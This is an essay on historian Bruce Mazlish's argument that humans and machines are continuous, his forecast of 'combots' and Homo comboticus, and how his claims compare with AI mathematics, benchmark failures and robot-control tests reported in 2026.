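# Bruce Mazlish on computers, artificial intelligence and "combots"

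## The historical argument that humans and machines are continuous

Bruce Mazlish (1923–2016) was an American historian of ideas who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1955 to 2003. He took his doctorate in modern European history at Columbia and helped edit the journal *History and Theory* during its first ten years. He reached a wide public with psychohistory, which uses psychoanalytic ideas to explain historical figures. He applied it to Richard Nixon, Henry Kissinger and the philosophers James and John Stuart Mill. His writing on machines belongs with that work. He argued that no sharp line separates humans from the machines they build, and that we find this hard to accept because it hurts our pride.

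Mazlish made the case twice under the title "The Fourth Discontinuity". The first version was a fifteen-page essay in the journal *Technology and Culture* in January 1967. It opened with a Mischa Richter cartoon from the *New Yorker* of 1 November 1958, in which a computer presents two scientists with the message "I think, therefore I am", according to a course page on City Tech OpenLab (2018). *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and commentators were arguing over whether automation would free workers or replace them. Mazlish returned to the subject at a Stanford conference on humans, animals and machines, which Sosna's *General Introduction* to the conference papers dates to April 1987. Yale University Press published his book, *The Fourth Discontinuity: The Co-Evolution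 of Humans and Machines*, in September 1993. Its additions included his speculation about "combots", or computer-robots, and a new kind of human being to live with them.

### From three blows to a fourth discontinuity

The argument starts with Sigmund Freud, who wanted to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1920) wrote that the obstacle was more emotional than intellectual, because science had already wounded humanity's self-love. Copernicus dealt the cosmological blow by removing the earth from the centre of the universe. Darwin dealt the biological blow by showing that humans descend from animals and resemble them in mind as well as body. Freud's own field dealt the psychological blow by teaching that the ego "is not master in its own house", since much of mental life is unconscious and beyond the control of the will. Freud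 conceded that all three men had forerunners. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed in the third century BC that the earth circles the sun, and Schopenhauer had written of an unconscious will. But according to Freud, Copernicus's discovery wounded people only once it was generally recognised.

In *Freud and the Image of Man*, the psychologist Jerome Bruner (1956) wrote about continuity rather than injury, which had been Freud's theme. He began well before Copernicus, with the Greek thinkers who held that air, iron, water and bone are all forms of one underlying matter. Physics had profited from that idea ever since, but the study of human beings had not, because people kept defending what Bruner called a "cherished discontinuity", whether between humans and animals, dreams and waking reason, madness and sanity, or the child's mind and the adult's. He credited Darwin and Freud with breaking these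 discontinuities down. In his view, Freud contributed by proposing that people at their best and at their worst are "subject to a common set of explanations".

Mazlish used "discontinuity" to mean a supposed break that sets humans apart from something else in nature. He argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each removed one. He took these three names from Freud and the vocabulary from Bruner. In a passage that Hong quotes, he wrote that "a fourth and major discontinuity, or dichotomy, still exists in our time", the one between man and machine. He expected it to disappear once people recognised that humans and machines are continuous, and by 1993 he thought they were beginning to. According to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Fourth Discontinuity*, he wrote that people had "unthinkingly assumed" themselves to be more privileged in relation to machines than they are.

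Joining Freud to Bruner in this way gives the argument two standards of success. A claim wounds human pride in Freud's sense once enough people believe it, but a continuity in Bruner's sense holds only if one set of explanations covers both sides of the old divide, however people feel about it. Mazlish moves between these standards, which causes much of the difficulty with his fourth step.

### Dependence and likeness

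Mazlish wrote in 1967 that "we cannot think any longer of man without a machine", and that the sharp discontinuity between the two was "no longer tenable, in spite of the shock to our egos". The philosopher Edmund Byrne quotes these sentences with only an ellipsis between them in *Technology and Human Existence*, an essay from Jimmy Carter's presidency, but they make different claims. The first is that humans can no longer be understood apart from their machines. The second, as Mazlish explains it, is that the same concepts explain how humans and machines work, so that they differ in degree and not in kind. *Crossing the Fourth Discontinuity*, a futurist's undated web page on Explaining the Future, gives both claims as the two parts of the thesis of Mazlish's 1993 book.

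Evidence that humans depend on machines is easy to find. Byrne mentions patients who live by dialysis, and repeats the designer Buckminster Fuller's guess that half of humanity would be dead in two weeks if all machines went into the ocean. Mazlish called the evidence strong that humans evolved from other animals through "a continuous interaction of tool, physical, and mental-emotional changes" (p. 4 of the essay, quoted by a student in City Tech OpenLab's *After-Class Writing*, 2018). A number of anthropologists held similar views at the time, but Byrne thought the theory proved less than enthusiasts for technology wanted. He wrote that toolmaking functions in it much as a gantry does for a rocket, indispensable on the launching pad and then "out of sight, out of mind". A theory of how humans evolved does not establish what they need once fully evolved.

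But even if the dependence claim is entirely right, it does not support the likeness claim. People cannot live without air, but they do not resemble it. Farmers and wheat have altered each other over thousands of years. They are also distant relatives, but biologists know that from the evidence for common descent and would know it even if nobody had ever farmed.

Dialysis bears on both the claim that humans depend on machines and the claim that humans are like them. A patient who would die without the machine illustrates dependence. The machine and the kidney both clean blood across a membrane, so the same physical chemistry explains a good part of what each does. That is evidence of likeness, and it would be just as good if no patient had ever needed treatment. But it is evidence only about kidneys, and for the likeness claim to be the shock that Mazlish had in mind, something similar would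 have to hold for thinking and feeling.

### What the book's examples can show

Most of *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993) is history. It runs from the golem of Jewish legend to the film *Blade Runner*, and covers Linnaeus, Pavlov and the Industrial Revolution. It also discusses Leonardo's inventions, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Charles Babbage's early computing machines, according to Publishers Weekly's review.

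The most famous of the automata is the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson built in 1739. Parisians said that it "drank, ate, digested, cackled and swam", according to the book as quoted by Kirkus Reviews. Brewminate's *Ancient Dreams of Intelligent Machines* says that the duck had more than 400 moving parts in each wing and rubber tubing inside, but no digestive mechanism. The duck is strong evidence that Parisians were ready to believe clockwork could do what a living gut does, but it is not evidence about how real ducks work. If anything, it is a reason not to infer the same inner workings from the same outward behaviour, since it behaved like a real duck but worked differently.

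*Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) are novels, so they can document only dread. Hong finds the same dread in the 1960s, in a widespread "Frankenstein's fear" of thinking machines. In Butler's book, the citizens act first, giving up their machines and putting them in a museum because they believe, as Time's *The Mind in the Machine* has it, that the inventions would swallow up their souls. The Kirkus reviewer's description of the book as a story of machines in revolt is therefore not quite right. The chapter "The Book of the Machines", which Byrne quotes at length, gives the citizens' reasoning. It argues that withdrawing steam power all at once would be like doubling the population with no more food to give it, and that machines "act upon man and make him man", as he in turn makes them.

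This is the dependence claim, and something very like co-evolution, more than a century before Mazlish's book. Yet the Erewhonians conclude that they must get rid of the machines and bear the suffering. Byrne attributes this to an assumption that the machine is "a thing apart" from man, but his explanation overlooks much of the chapter. Its Erewhonian author asks who can draw the line where consciousness begins, says a hen's eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup, and fears that machines will develop consciousness as animals once did. He comes close to holding both of Mazlish's claims, but they only make him more afraid, which suggests that people can see themselves as continuous with machines without being reconciled to them.

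Babbage's Difference Engine is closer to evidence of likeness. It was designed to calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences increase by 2 each time. Adding 2 to the last difference gives 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25, without any multiplication. A clerk and a set of gears can both follow this procedure, and the same explanation accounts for how each gets the answer. But that explanation covers only the clerk's arithmetic. The dispute was about whether the rest of his thinking is of the same sort, which correct arithmetic could not settle.

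Another problem with inferring the nature of machines from the history of what people thought about them is that the meaning of "machine" has changed. According to the London Review of Books, Jessica Riskin's greatest contribution in *The Restless Clock*, her history of the long argument over whether living things are mechanisms, is to ask what people thought machines were when they said they were like or unlike them. Someone who denied being a clock in 1700 was denying something different from someone who denied being a computer in 1967. Mazlish's history is good evidence that the comparison is old and has often frightened people, but it is not evidence of who was right about it.

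### What finding would remove the fourth discontinuity

The steps that Mazlish credits to Copernicus and Darwin rest on findings that could have turned out differently. If the movements of the planets had fitted a stationary earth better, or if human anatomy had shown no kinship with that of apes, the old divisions would have remained.

Freud's step is shakier. Bruner, who admired him, called his work a "proto-theory" and attributed much of its success to imagery, because people recognised the drama in which the id, the ego and the super-ego were characters. Bruner thought the idea of the "Freudian slip" had perhaps done more than any rigorous academic theory to persuade people that human behaviour follows laws. That may well be true, but it means people gave up one of the distinctions in the series largely because of persuasive imagery, so it is not much help as a precedent for the fourth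 step. Even three sound precedents would not be enough, since Freud compiled his list from barriers that had already fallen, and we can infer little from such a list about those that remain.

Bruner's aside on alchemy is relevant here. The alchemists also based their case on the continuity of matter. They were right that lead and gold are made of the same stuff, but knowing this did not give them the particular facts about atomic nuclei that they would have needed. Similarly, one can accept that humans and computers both consist of ordinary matter obeying ordinary laws and still not know whether a computer does anything like thinking.

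Machines also differ from planets and apes in that people keep making new ones. The earth was moving before Copernicus said so, but a claim that humans and machines work alike could be false of every machine that existed in 1967 and true of one built later, so it is partly a forecast. The older thesis that human beings are mechanisms does not depend on which machines exist at the time. It matches the first three steps better, though it is harder to prove.

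Showing that humans and machines are continuous would take explanations developed for one that also predict something about the other. Cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines, supplied a small example. Wiener held that a person reaching for an object and a torpedo following its target both correct themselves by feedback. Engineers knew that a feedback system that overcorrects will swing back and forth around its mark. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener recalled asking the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether patients ever did the same. Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, a condition often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener had used a concept from engineering to predict how human movement can fail. A fourth step comparable to Darwin's would need a great many such results for reasoning, memory and emotion.

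In 1955 John Kemeny thought it was enough for the continuity argument that "for every human activity we can conceive of a mechanical counterpart", as Hong quotes him. But a counterpart may be conceivable, or even built, and still work quite differently inside, as Vaucanson's mechanical duck did. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser replied to claims like Kemeny's that computer intelligence does not grow, has no emotional basis and is "shallowly motivated". Neisser's claims are about particular machines, and somebody could check them.

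### A metaphor, or a cure

The Kirkus Reviews critic found it "demonstrable" that people and machines have shaped each other, but wrote that the idea that they share an essential nature seems, "at least as treated here, destined to remain a metaphor". The review is a short trade notice and gives no argument, but it objects to the right claim.

The worry about metaphor has a good parallel in biology, where describing organisms and machines in the same words was fruitful without necessarily providing a shared explanation. In 1970 the geneticist François Jacob described heredity in terms of information, message and code, and compared an egg's genetic material to a computer's magnetic tape, apparently applying one set of concepts to both organism and machine. The historian Lily Kay, whom Hong discusses, argued that "information" had by then become a metaphor. Evelyn Fox Keller, who disagreed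 with Kay about how much the new sciences had affected molecular biology, thought biologists had taken metaphors from information theory but found almost no use for the theory itself.

Byrne read Mazlish differently, in a way that makes the objection less pressing. He took the 1967 essay to say that it is "therapeutically important" for people to adopt a positive attitude to machines, an adjustment comparable to the earlier ones to Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. This reading fits Mazlish's work as a psychohistorian and the essay's talk of shocks to the ego. It also changes what would count as support for his argument, because a therapy succeeds if it helps people, whether or not machines resemble them.

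Taken as therapy, though, the argument inherits a weakness from Freud. He attributed resistance to psychoanalysis to the wound it inflicted on people's vanity, and so treated disagreement as a symptom. But people may distrust machines for other reasons. Byrne writes that for most people on the planet, "they" and not "we" decide about technology and reap most of the benefit, and that these people feel powerless. Thinking of themselves as continuous with machines would not change that.

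Mazlish could reply to the Kirkus critic that he denied only a sharp break between humans and machines. This does not require them to be the same, and according to Publishers Weekly, he held only that they differ in degree. The critic's phrase "same essential nature" therefore overstates his thesis. But a difference of degree has to be a difference in something. Darwin could point to traits that vary by small steps from one species to the next. Mazlish would have to say which traits vary this way between people and machines, and how to measure them.

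His better reply is the sentence about tools and evolution. If toolmaking helped form the human body and mind, machines were not a later addition to an already complete human nature, and any account of people that begins without their tools is wrong from the start. The publisher's description on BooksDirect's page for *The Fourth Discontinuity* says the book argues along these lines, that the way to understand human nature is to look at people together with the things they have built. The evolutionary argument partly answers Byrne's gantry comparison, because people have never left their tools behind as a rocket leaves its gantry. It also strengthens the dependence claim a good deal and makes tools part of the explanation of how humans came to think. But it supports neither Kemeny nor Neisser on the separate question that divided them, whether a tool could think.

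## Mazlish's claims about thinking machines, combots and a new human species

By 1993 Mazlish was writing about tools that might both think and move around, which he called "combots", or computer-robots. Publishers Weekly explains the word in its review of *The Fourth Discontinuity* but doesn't say why he coined it. The word distinguishes these machines from office computers of the time, which could calculate but not lift anything, and from robots that work without a computer. A combot would act on its own calculations, unlike the gigantic General Electric robot of 1969 that Hong mentions, which followed the movements of a human being who in effect did its thinking.

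Mazlish forecast that combots, living in symbiosis with people, may become a new species, and that people may themselves become "something like a new species" as they grow more mechanical in body and mind. He named this new human *Homo comboticus* and expected it to replace "precomputer Man". The quoted phrases are his, as reported by Publishers Weekly, whose reviewer called the scenario "heady".

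### Whether a computer can think

If people and machines differ only in degree, then computers must already do something on the same continuum as human thinking, or later ones must be able to. WHSmith's page for the book mentions computer robots "being programmed to think" without questioning whether this is possible. Neither Publishers Weekly nor Kirkus Reviews credits Mazlish with a test for thinking, or with a view on whether a machine could feel or be conscious. Kirkus reports that he drew on Freud and Pavlov for the "mechanistic aspects of behavior", but this narrows the gap only by making humans look more like machines. A dog that learns to salivate at a signal shows that appetite follows rules, and human appetite may well follow similar ones, but this doesn't show whether any computer has an appetite.

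*Computers and the Nature of Man* (Grabiner, 1986) reviewed the disputes over tests that other people had proposed. Alan Turing had suggested that we should consider a machine to be thinking if it could pass for human in a full range of conversations, whatever went on inside it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, who like Mazlish worked at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching cues. If the user mentioned a mother, the program asked about the family, and if a sentence did not fit its script, it returned to an earlier topic that the user had introduced with the word "my". Some people suggested that ELIZA had passed Turing's test, which shocked Weizenbaum, who knew how little was going on inside. ELIZA had come nowhere near a full range of conversations, so their reaction, like the response to Vaucanson's duck, is evidence of how readily people are taken in.

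In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that even a machine that did pass might understand nothing. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. The man's answers could satisfy fluent speakers outside, yet he would have no idea what they meant. Gary Chapman's *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999), a column in the Los Angeles Times, describes a related argument of Searle's as "devastating". That is too strong, because critics of the Chinese room had a serious answer, that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese even if the man does not. According to Grabiner, Searle objected to equating understanding with being a formal system, not to the idea that metal and circuits could think. His argument therefore threatens Mazlish less than it seems to, since one could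 accept it entirely and still hold that humans are continuous with some possible machine, though not because it runs the right program.

The BACON programs of Gary Bradshaw, Pat Langley and Herbert Simon offered Mazlish better evidence, because their makers wanted to explain how scientists reason as well as to match their results. The programs looked for laws in data. One of these was Joseph Black's law for the temperature of a mixture of two liquids:

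c₁m₁T₁ + c₂m₂T₂ = (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)f

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, T₁ and T₂ the starting temperatures and f the final temperature. The specific heats, c₁ and c₂, are the amounts of heat needed to warm a given mass of each substance by one degree. According to Grabiner, BACON started with equal volumes of water and found that f rose by half a degree for every degree added to either starting temperature. It then varied the masses. When mercury replaced one of the volumes of water, the equation needed an extra coefficient that changed with the substance. This coefficient was specific heat, a quantity Black himself had needed to invent.

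The three programmers said that BACON started "from the same point the scientists did". If so, one explanation would cover a piece of reasoning in both a chemist and a machine, as the likeness claim requires. But BACON was given data already sorted into substances, masses and temperatures, and recognizing that these were the things to measure may have been much of Black's achievement.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers were wrong to assume that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information. He held that people create their world of facts by living in it, and can therefore tell what is essential. Enthusiasts had promised in 1960 that computers would become chess champions, prove important new theorems and translate natural languages, and in 1972 Dreyfus gleefully pointed out that they had done none of these things. Computers have since done all three. His point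 about living in the world is separate, and a combot could answer it better than a desktop computer could, because it would have to find its way among real objects. This is probably the best reason for having the word "combot", though neither review suggests that Mazlish coined it with this in mind.

### Feeling and self-knowledge

Many people in the 1960s were willing to say that computers might think, as long as they could not feel. Hong describes it as a decade when the perceived essence of humanity moved from intelligence to emotion. One of his examples is Jacob Bronowski, the mathematician who wrote *The Western Intellectual Tradition* (1960) with Mazlish.

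In *The Identity of Man* (1965), Bronowski saw the computer as a flexible machine that regulates itself by feedback. He thought it could reason, "I won't do this again because it hit others last time", since Newton's laws are enough to calculate a collision. But he argued that only a human being could think, "I won't do this again because it embarrassed others last time." He counted this thought as knowledge of the self because it requires us to recognise ourselves in other people.

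A program could learn from records which actions embarrass people, and avoid those actions, without recognising itself in anyone. It would behave like Bronowski's considerate person, but for a different reason. Bronowski is therefore claiming a difference in kind, and even a reliably well-mannered machine would not refute him. If he is right, the likeness claim fails for an important part of the mind.

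Neisser's objections are easier to reconcile with Mazlish's view, because growth and motivation, two of the things Neisser found deficient in computers, are matters of degree. Wiener was already describing machines that learned from the games they played. Neisser also thought the defects did not matter in technical work, where the criteria for solving a problem are fairly simple, but became extremely important when people used computers to make social decisions, where the criteria are as subtle as human motives. Someone who believes that humans and machines differ only in degree could accept that the size of the gap depends on the task.

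His remaining complaint, that computers lack an emotional basis, is harder to place on a scale. Hong connects it with a then-new theory that emotions are appraisals, so that fearing something is partly judging it harmful to oneself. Hong takes this to support the idea that emotion is uniquely human, but it could equally support Mazlish, because it brings feeling closer to judgement, which computers seemed better able to imitate. Manfred Clynes, who coined the word "cyborg" with Nathan Kline in 1960 for a hybrid of organism and artefact, claimed ten years later that human emotions could be induced artificially. But an appraisal requires that something be at stake for whoever makes it. People fear nuclear war because it could kill them. A combot with sensors could register damage to its arm, and engineers could program it to avoid more, but this would not show that the damage mattered to it.

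Using emotion to distinguish humans from machines is also odd. On the older view that Hong traces to Descartes, animals could feel but not think, so reason made humans special. Once machines seemed to reason, people turned instead to feeling, which they share with dogs. Anyone who relies on feeling to resist Mazlish's fourth step is therefore relying on the continuity between humans and animals that Darwin's step established.

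### Combots as a species

Others had talked of machines in this way before Mazlish. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that specialists in the field twenty years earlier had spoken of creating "a new species for the planet". If the forecast about combots is taken literally, they have to meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary and pass on some of their variations, and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ.

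Combots would certainly vary. They would have inheritance of a sort, because factories copy designs and programmers copy code, and they would face selection when buyers and engineers dropped the models that did badly. Selection by humans would still count, as it does in domestic breeding, which Darwin discussed at the start of *On the Origin of Species*, with a long section on pigeons. Combots would need human factories to multiply, but this is not a strong objection, since viruses need other organisms' cells.

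The more serious difference is that an engineer can work out in advance which change would help and then make it, whereas a pigeon breeder can choose only among the birds that hatch. When the engineer succeeds, planning explains why the machine works far more than selection does. "Species" is a worse fit than "evolution". Biologists usually treat two populations of animals as separate species if they do not interbreed, but a designer can combine the hand of one combot with the software of another in a third, so no barrier would separate the lines. Calling combots a species is an analogy until they build and modify their own successors.

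Rob Kling, who organised a symposium on intelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999, raised an objection that also bears on selection. According to Chapman, he asked of superintelligent machines, "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" Kling observed that manufacturers wanted robotic arms for narrow tasks and had very little use for general intelligence. Demand for general-purpose AI has grown enormously since then, but his question is still relevant because buyers influence which machines get built, much as the environment influences which organisms survive. Neither Mazlish's reviewers nor Chapman's account of the later forecasters gives buyers' demand much of a role.

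### *Homo comboticus*

Mazlish hedged the forecast about people with "something like", and the hedge was necessary because machines can change a person's life completely without changing what that person's children inherit. Neither being on dialysis nor learning to program, for example, changes the genes a person passes on. The anthropologist Weston La Barre, whom Byrne quotes, drew the natural conclusion that "man's machines evolve now, not anatomical man". La Barre held that all human brains evolve together with everything that human hands can manipulate, as a single thing. On that view, we should not expect a new human species, because the change happens outside the body. Byrne says that most writers on the subject thought of the change as cultural, and he describes Mazlish's 1967 essay in the same terms.

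Human practices sometimes alter human biology. Where people kept dairy herds, adults who could digest milk tended to leave more children, and their descendants still have the trait. But that change took thousands of years and did not produce a new species, and computers have existed for only a few generations. Genetic engineering, which Mazlish also discussed, could change what children inherit much faster. That would be literal biological change, but it would not require combots.

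The word "replace" suggests another possibility. Palaeontologists sometimes give a lineage a new species name once it has changed enough, even if it never split in two. *Homo comboticus* could be a species in that sense if the whole human population changed together, but the bodily changes would still have to outlast the machines. If someone took away the computers and the artificial parts, and the next generation grew up as "precomputer Man", the name would have described a way of life rather than a species.

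Taking the name literally also raises a moral problem. Byrne quotes Zbigniew Brzezinski, an adviser to President Carter, asking whether the "technologically dominant and conditioned technetron" or the "backward agrarian" is the truer human being. Byrne thought this was self-congratulation by a technological elite. Mazlish's forecast need not rank anyone, but most people alive in 1993 had never used a computer, and it is uncomfortable to tell them that they will be replaced.

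### Symbiosis or succession

Hans Moravec's *The Age of Robots* appeared in 1993, the same year as Mazlish's book. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He thought a thousandfold increase in computer power within the decade should make reptile-like machines possible. Over the next half-century, he thought, robots would gain a mammal's ability to learn, then a primate's ability to model its surroundings, and finally human reasoning. He wrote that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or "transformed itself into something quite new", depending on how one looked at it.

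Moravec offered two descriptions of a single event, in which machines carry on from us and we may count them as ourselves if we like. Mazlish forecast two separate changes, and humans and combots would both exist afterwards. By 1999, Chapman reports, Moravec was calling the machines our "mind children" and had suggested that the purpose of human beings is to build the species that succeeds them. Natural selection gives no species a purpose of that kind. Moravec's animal comparisons also rank robots' performance and don't describe their descent, since a robot that learns like a mammal need not have a reptile-like robot among its ancestors.

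Mazlish's idea of symbiosis avoids talk of purpose, but it fits awkwardly with his main thesis. Symbiosis is a close and lasting association between different species, and it often works because the partners are unlike. In a lichen, the alga makes sugar from sunlight, which the fungus cannot do. Symbiosis with combots would be another case of dependence without likeness. Symbiosis can also end in merger, as it did when free-living bacteria became the mitochondria of other cells. If people did grow mechanical in body and mind while machines learned to think, it might become difficult to identify two separate partners.

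The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee distinguished between these outcomes in *The Coevolution* (2020). According to Ellen Ahlness's 2021 review of the book, Lee thinks symbiosis is more likely than annihilation or integration, and suggests that humans and machines may be approaching obligate symbiosis, in which neither can live without the other. Machines already depend on humans in this way. Humans need machines to sustain their present numbers and comforts, but they lived without computers until the 1940s.

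Lee is more careful than Mazlish about what is literal. He describes digital machines as living beings that respond to stimuli and need nourishment, but says that whether they are alive matters less than whether the metaphor helps us understand how they interact with people. The Kirkus critic's complaint that Mazlish's shared essence remained a metaphor would hardly trouble him. Lee also rejects the most direct argument that humans and machines are alike, which assumes that human thinking is digital and algorithmic. Ahlness reports that he calls this premise "faith, not fact" and gives a chapter to embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on a living body as well as a computing brain. Lee argues that machines already have forms of intelligence different from ours and in many ways beyond it, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale on which intelligence differs only in degree.

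### Whether fear is a symptom or a warning

In 1967 Mazlish treated the fear of machines mainly as resistance, and Byrne reads his essay as a kind of therapy for it. The book's view seems more mixed. Publishers Weekly says Mazlish ponders "our ambivalent relationship to technology" in it, and the description on WHSmith's page opens with writers' worries about computers and biogenetic creations taking over human life. But neither Publishers Weekly nor Kirkus reports any particular danger that Mazlish asked readers to guard against, so the evidence that he also took the fear as a warning is weak.

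Two cases that Hong recounts complicate the idea that feeling closer to machines is good for people. In 1959 the psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim described Joey, a boy who believed he was a machine and connected himself to imaginary motors and tubes. Bettelheim blamed the parents for treating him mechanically, a kind of explanation that psychiatrists have since abandoned. Joey's problem was clearly not too sharp a line between himself and machines, and he improved as he learned to relate to people. In 1965 the *New York Times* reported on autistic children who would speak to a computerised typewriter but not to people. The typewriter talked, listened and never punished them, and after a year they began responding to human conversation. It may have helped them because it was unlike the people they knew.

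Wounded pride also doesn't explain the fears of people who had already accepted the continuity between humans and machines. Wiener had used one theory of feedback to describe both people and torpedoes, yet in 1960 he warned about the speed and badly chosen goals of machines that might fight a nuclear war as they would play a game. Such a machine could follow its rules to a nominal victory that wiped out humanity, and it would work so fast that people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

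Neisser's reasoning is even more of a problem for Mazlish. He wrote that if machines thought as people do, we would have no more reason to fear them than to fear one another. He thought they did not, and that this difference made them dangerous in social decisions. If he was right, persuading people that machines already think like humans would remove a sensible caution.

Weizenbaum saw a danger in persuading people that they are information processors. He thought this was false, since people understand language through experiences such as love and trust that machines cannot share. Grabiner reports that he thought it would also be morally wrong, because those who think of people as programmed machines will treat them accordingly. Mazlish could answer that a difference of degree can still matter a great deal morally, and that Darwin's continuity between humans and animals has led many people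 to treat animals better without treating humans worse. That is a fair answer, but it depends on whether people respond to the comparison by thinking more of machines or less of humans.

Byrne sorts the fears more practically. He writes that we fear what we cannot control, and he distinguishes between technologies that no single individual can control, those that no single institution can control, and those that humanity as a whole cannot control. Collective action can deal with many of the technologies that an individual cannot control. Byrne thought logic alone could not settle whether any technology is entirely beyond human control. If combots were, people would have good reason to fear them, however well they had adjusted to being continuous with machines.

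## How the claims compare with AI systems and their users since 1993

Mazlish's forecasts concerned machines that nobody had built in 1993. Some of them now exist, but comparing them with what he wrote requires several kinds of evidence. Success rates measure what a machine can do. To assess the likeness claim, we also need to know how the machine does it. Finding out whether people have stopped setting themselves apart from machines requires studying people rather than testing machines.

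### Hard proofs and easy questions

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. When a globe turns, almost every point on it moves, but the axis as a whole stays where it was. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. In any finite number of dimensions above one, every linear transformation over the complex numbers has an invariant subspace. The open question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting that matters most in mathematical physics, also leaves in place some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space. According to the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the paper gives a counterexample,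 an operator with no such subspace. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen had announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, but withdrew it when they could not close a gap in the argument.

An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier problem, about subspaces that are invariant under every operator commuting with a given one. OpenAI had built its operator from blocks and separated them with projections that commute with the operator. But the range of such a projection is an invariant subspace, so the method could not settle the harder question without changes. Claude's version instead couples copies of a block through small perturbations.

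Mathematicians often work like this, taking a recent method and changing the part that stops it from going further. This case is better evidence for the likeness claim than BACON, whose programmers had sorted the data in advance. But the evidence comes from what the model read and wrote. It leaves out what happened inside the model in between, which an explanation covering both Claude and a human mathematician would have to include.

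The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out that no machine checks whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind. Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three separate checkers and unfolded the definitions to confirm that they describe a Hilbert space (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Much like the man in Searle's room, a proof checker follows rules for symbols without needing any idea of what they mean, which is why mathematicians can trust it. For the same reason, its verdict is only about the proof and doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

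Some machine proofs are too long for any reader to take in. For Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof has 129 pages. According to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 takes up more than 250,000 pages. A difference in length is clearly one of degree, even when it is large enough to look like a difference in kind from human mathematics. Human mathematicians needed some ten thousand pages, spread over many papers, to classify the finite simple groups, and no single reader finds those easy to take in either.

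The way models fail fits Mazlish's claims less well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and four close variants of each question. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the scores overstate how often models fail at easy things in general.

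Still, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. People who can do research in operator theory can usually count mugs. Wiener had inferred that human movement and torpedoes share a mechanism partly because they fail in the same way. By the same reasoning, failures this different suggest that the mechanisms differ, at least in vision. They are also evidence against placing people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Mazlish could answer that there are many scales, as there are many traits on which species differ, and that machines are high on some and low on others. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than "they differ in degree" first suggests.

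Neither the proof nor the exam shows whether a model is conscious. A conscious person who is colour-blind might fail the exam's question about the colours of letters in a neon sign, and never misreading a label doesn't make a barcode scanner conscious. What models write about themselves is also poor evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic said of an earlier mathematical result that "even Claude was surprised by its own finding" and was sceptical at first, possibly because it had learned in training that open problems are hard. But training on text about hard problems would produce sceptical sentences whether or not Claude felt surprised.

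### Intellect without a robot

Since 1993 the computer half of the combot has advanced a great deal without the robot half. Moravec had expected robots to master animal skills first and human reasoning last, but the order has been closer to the reverse, with models proving theorems before robots could do the washing.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, shows how wide the gap is. The company gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts the models together got only five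 dishes into the dishwasher, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Cloth and crockery are harder to describe in code than piano keys. A simulation can also leave out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle.

Tests on real robots gave similar results. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a trial in which the robotics company XDOF had the same model control two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous attempts. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, an OpenAI employee had already given GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and it produced a surprisingly good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after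 five tries.

Each of these robots is a temporary pairing of a model with whatever hardware someone has connected to it, rather than a model with a body of its own. The same model can run one machine in the morning and another in the afternoon, or work all day on spreadsheets. Mazlish's combot, by contrast, was a single thing that might count as a member of a species.

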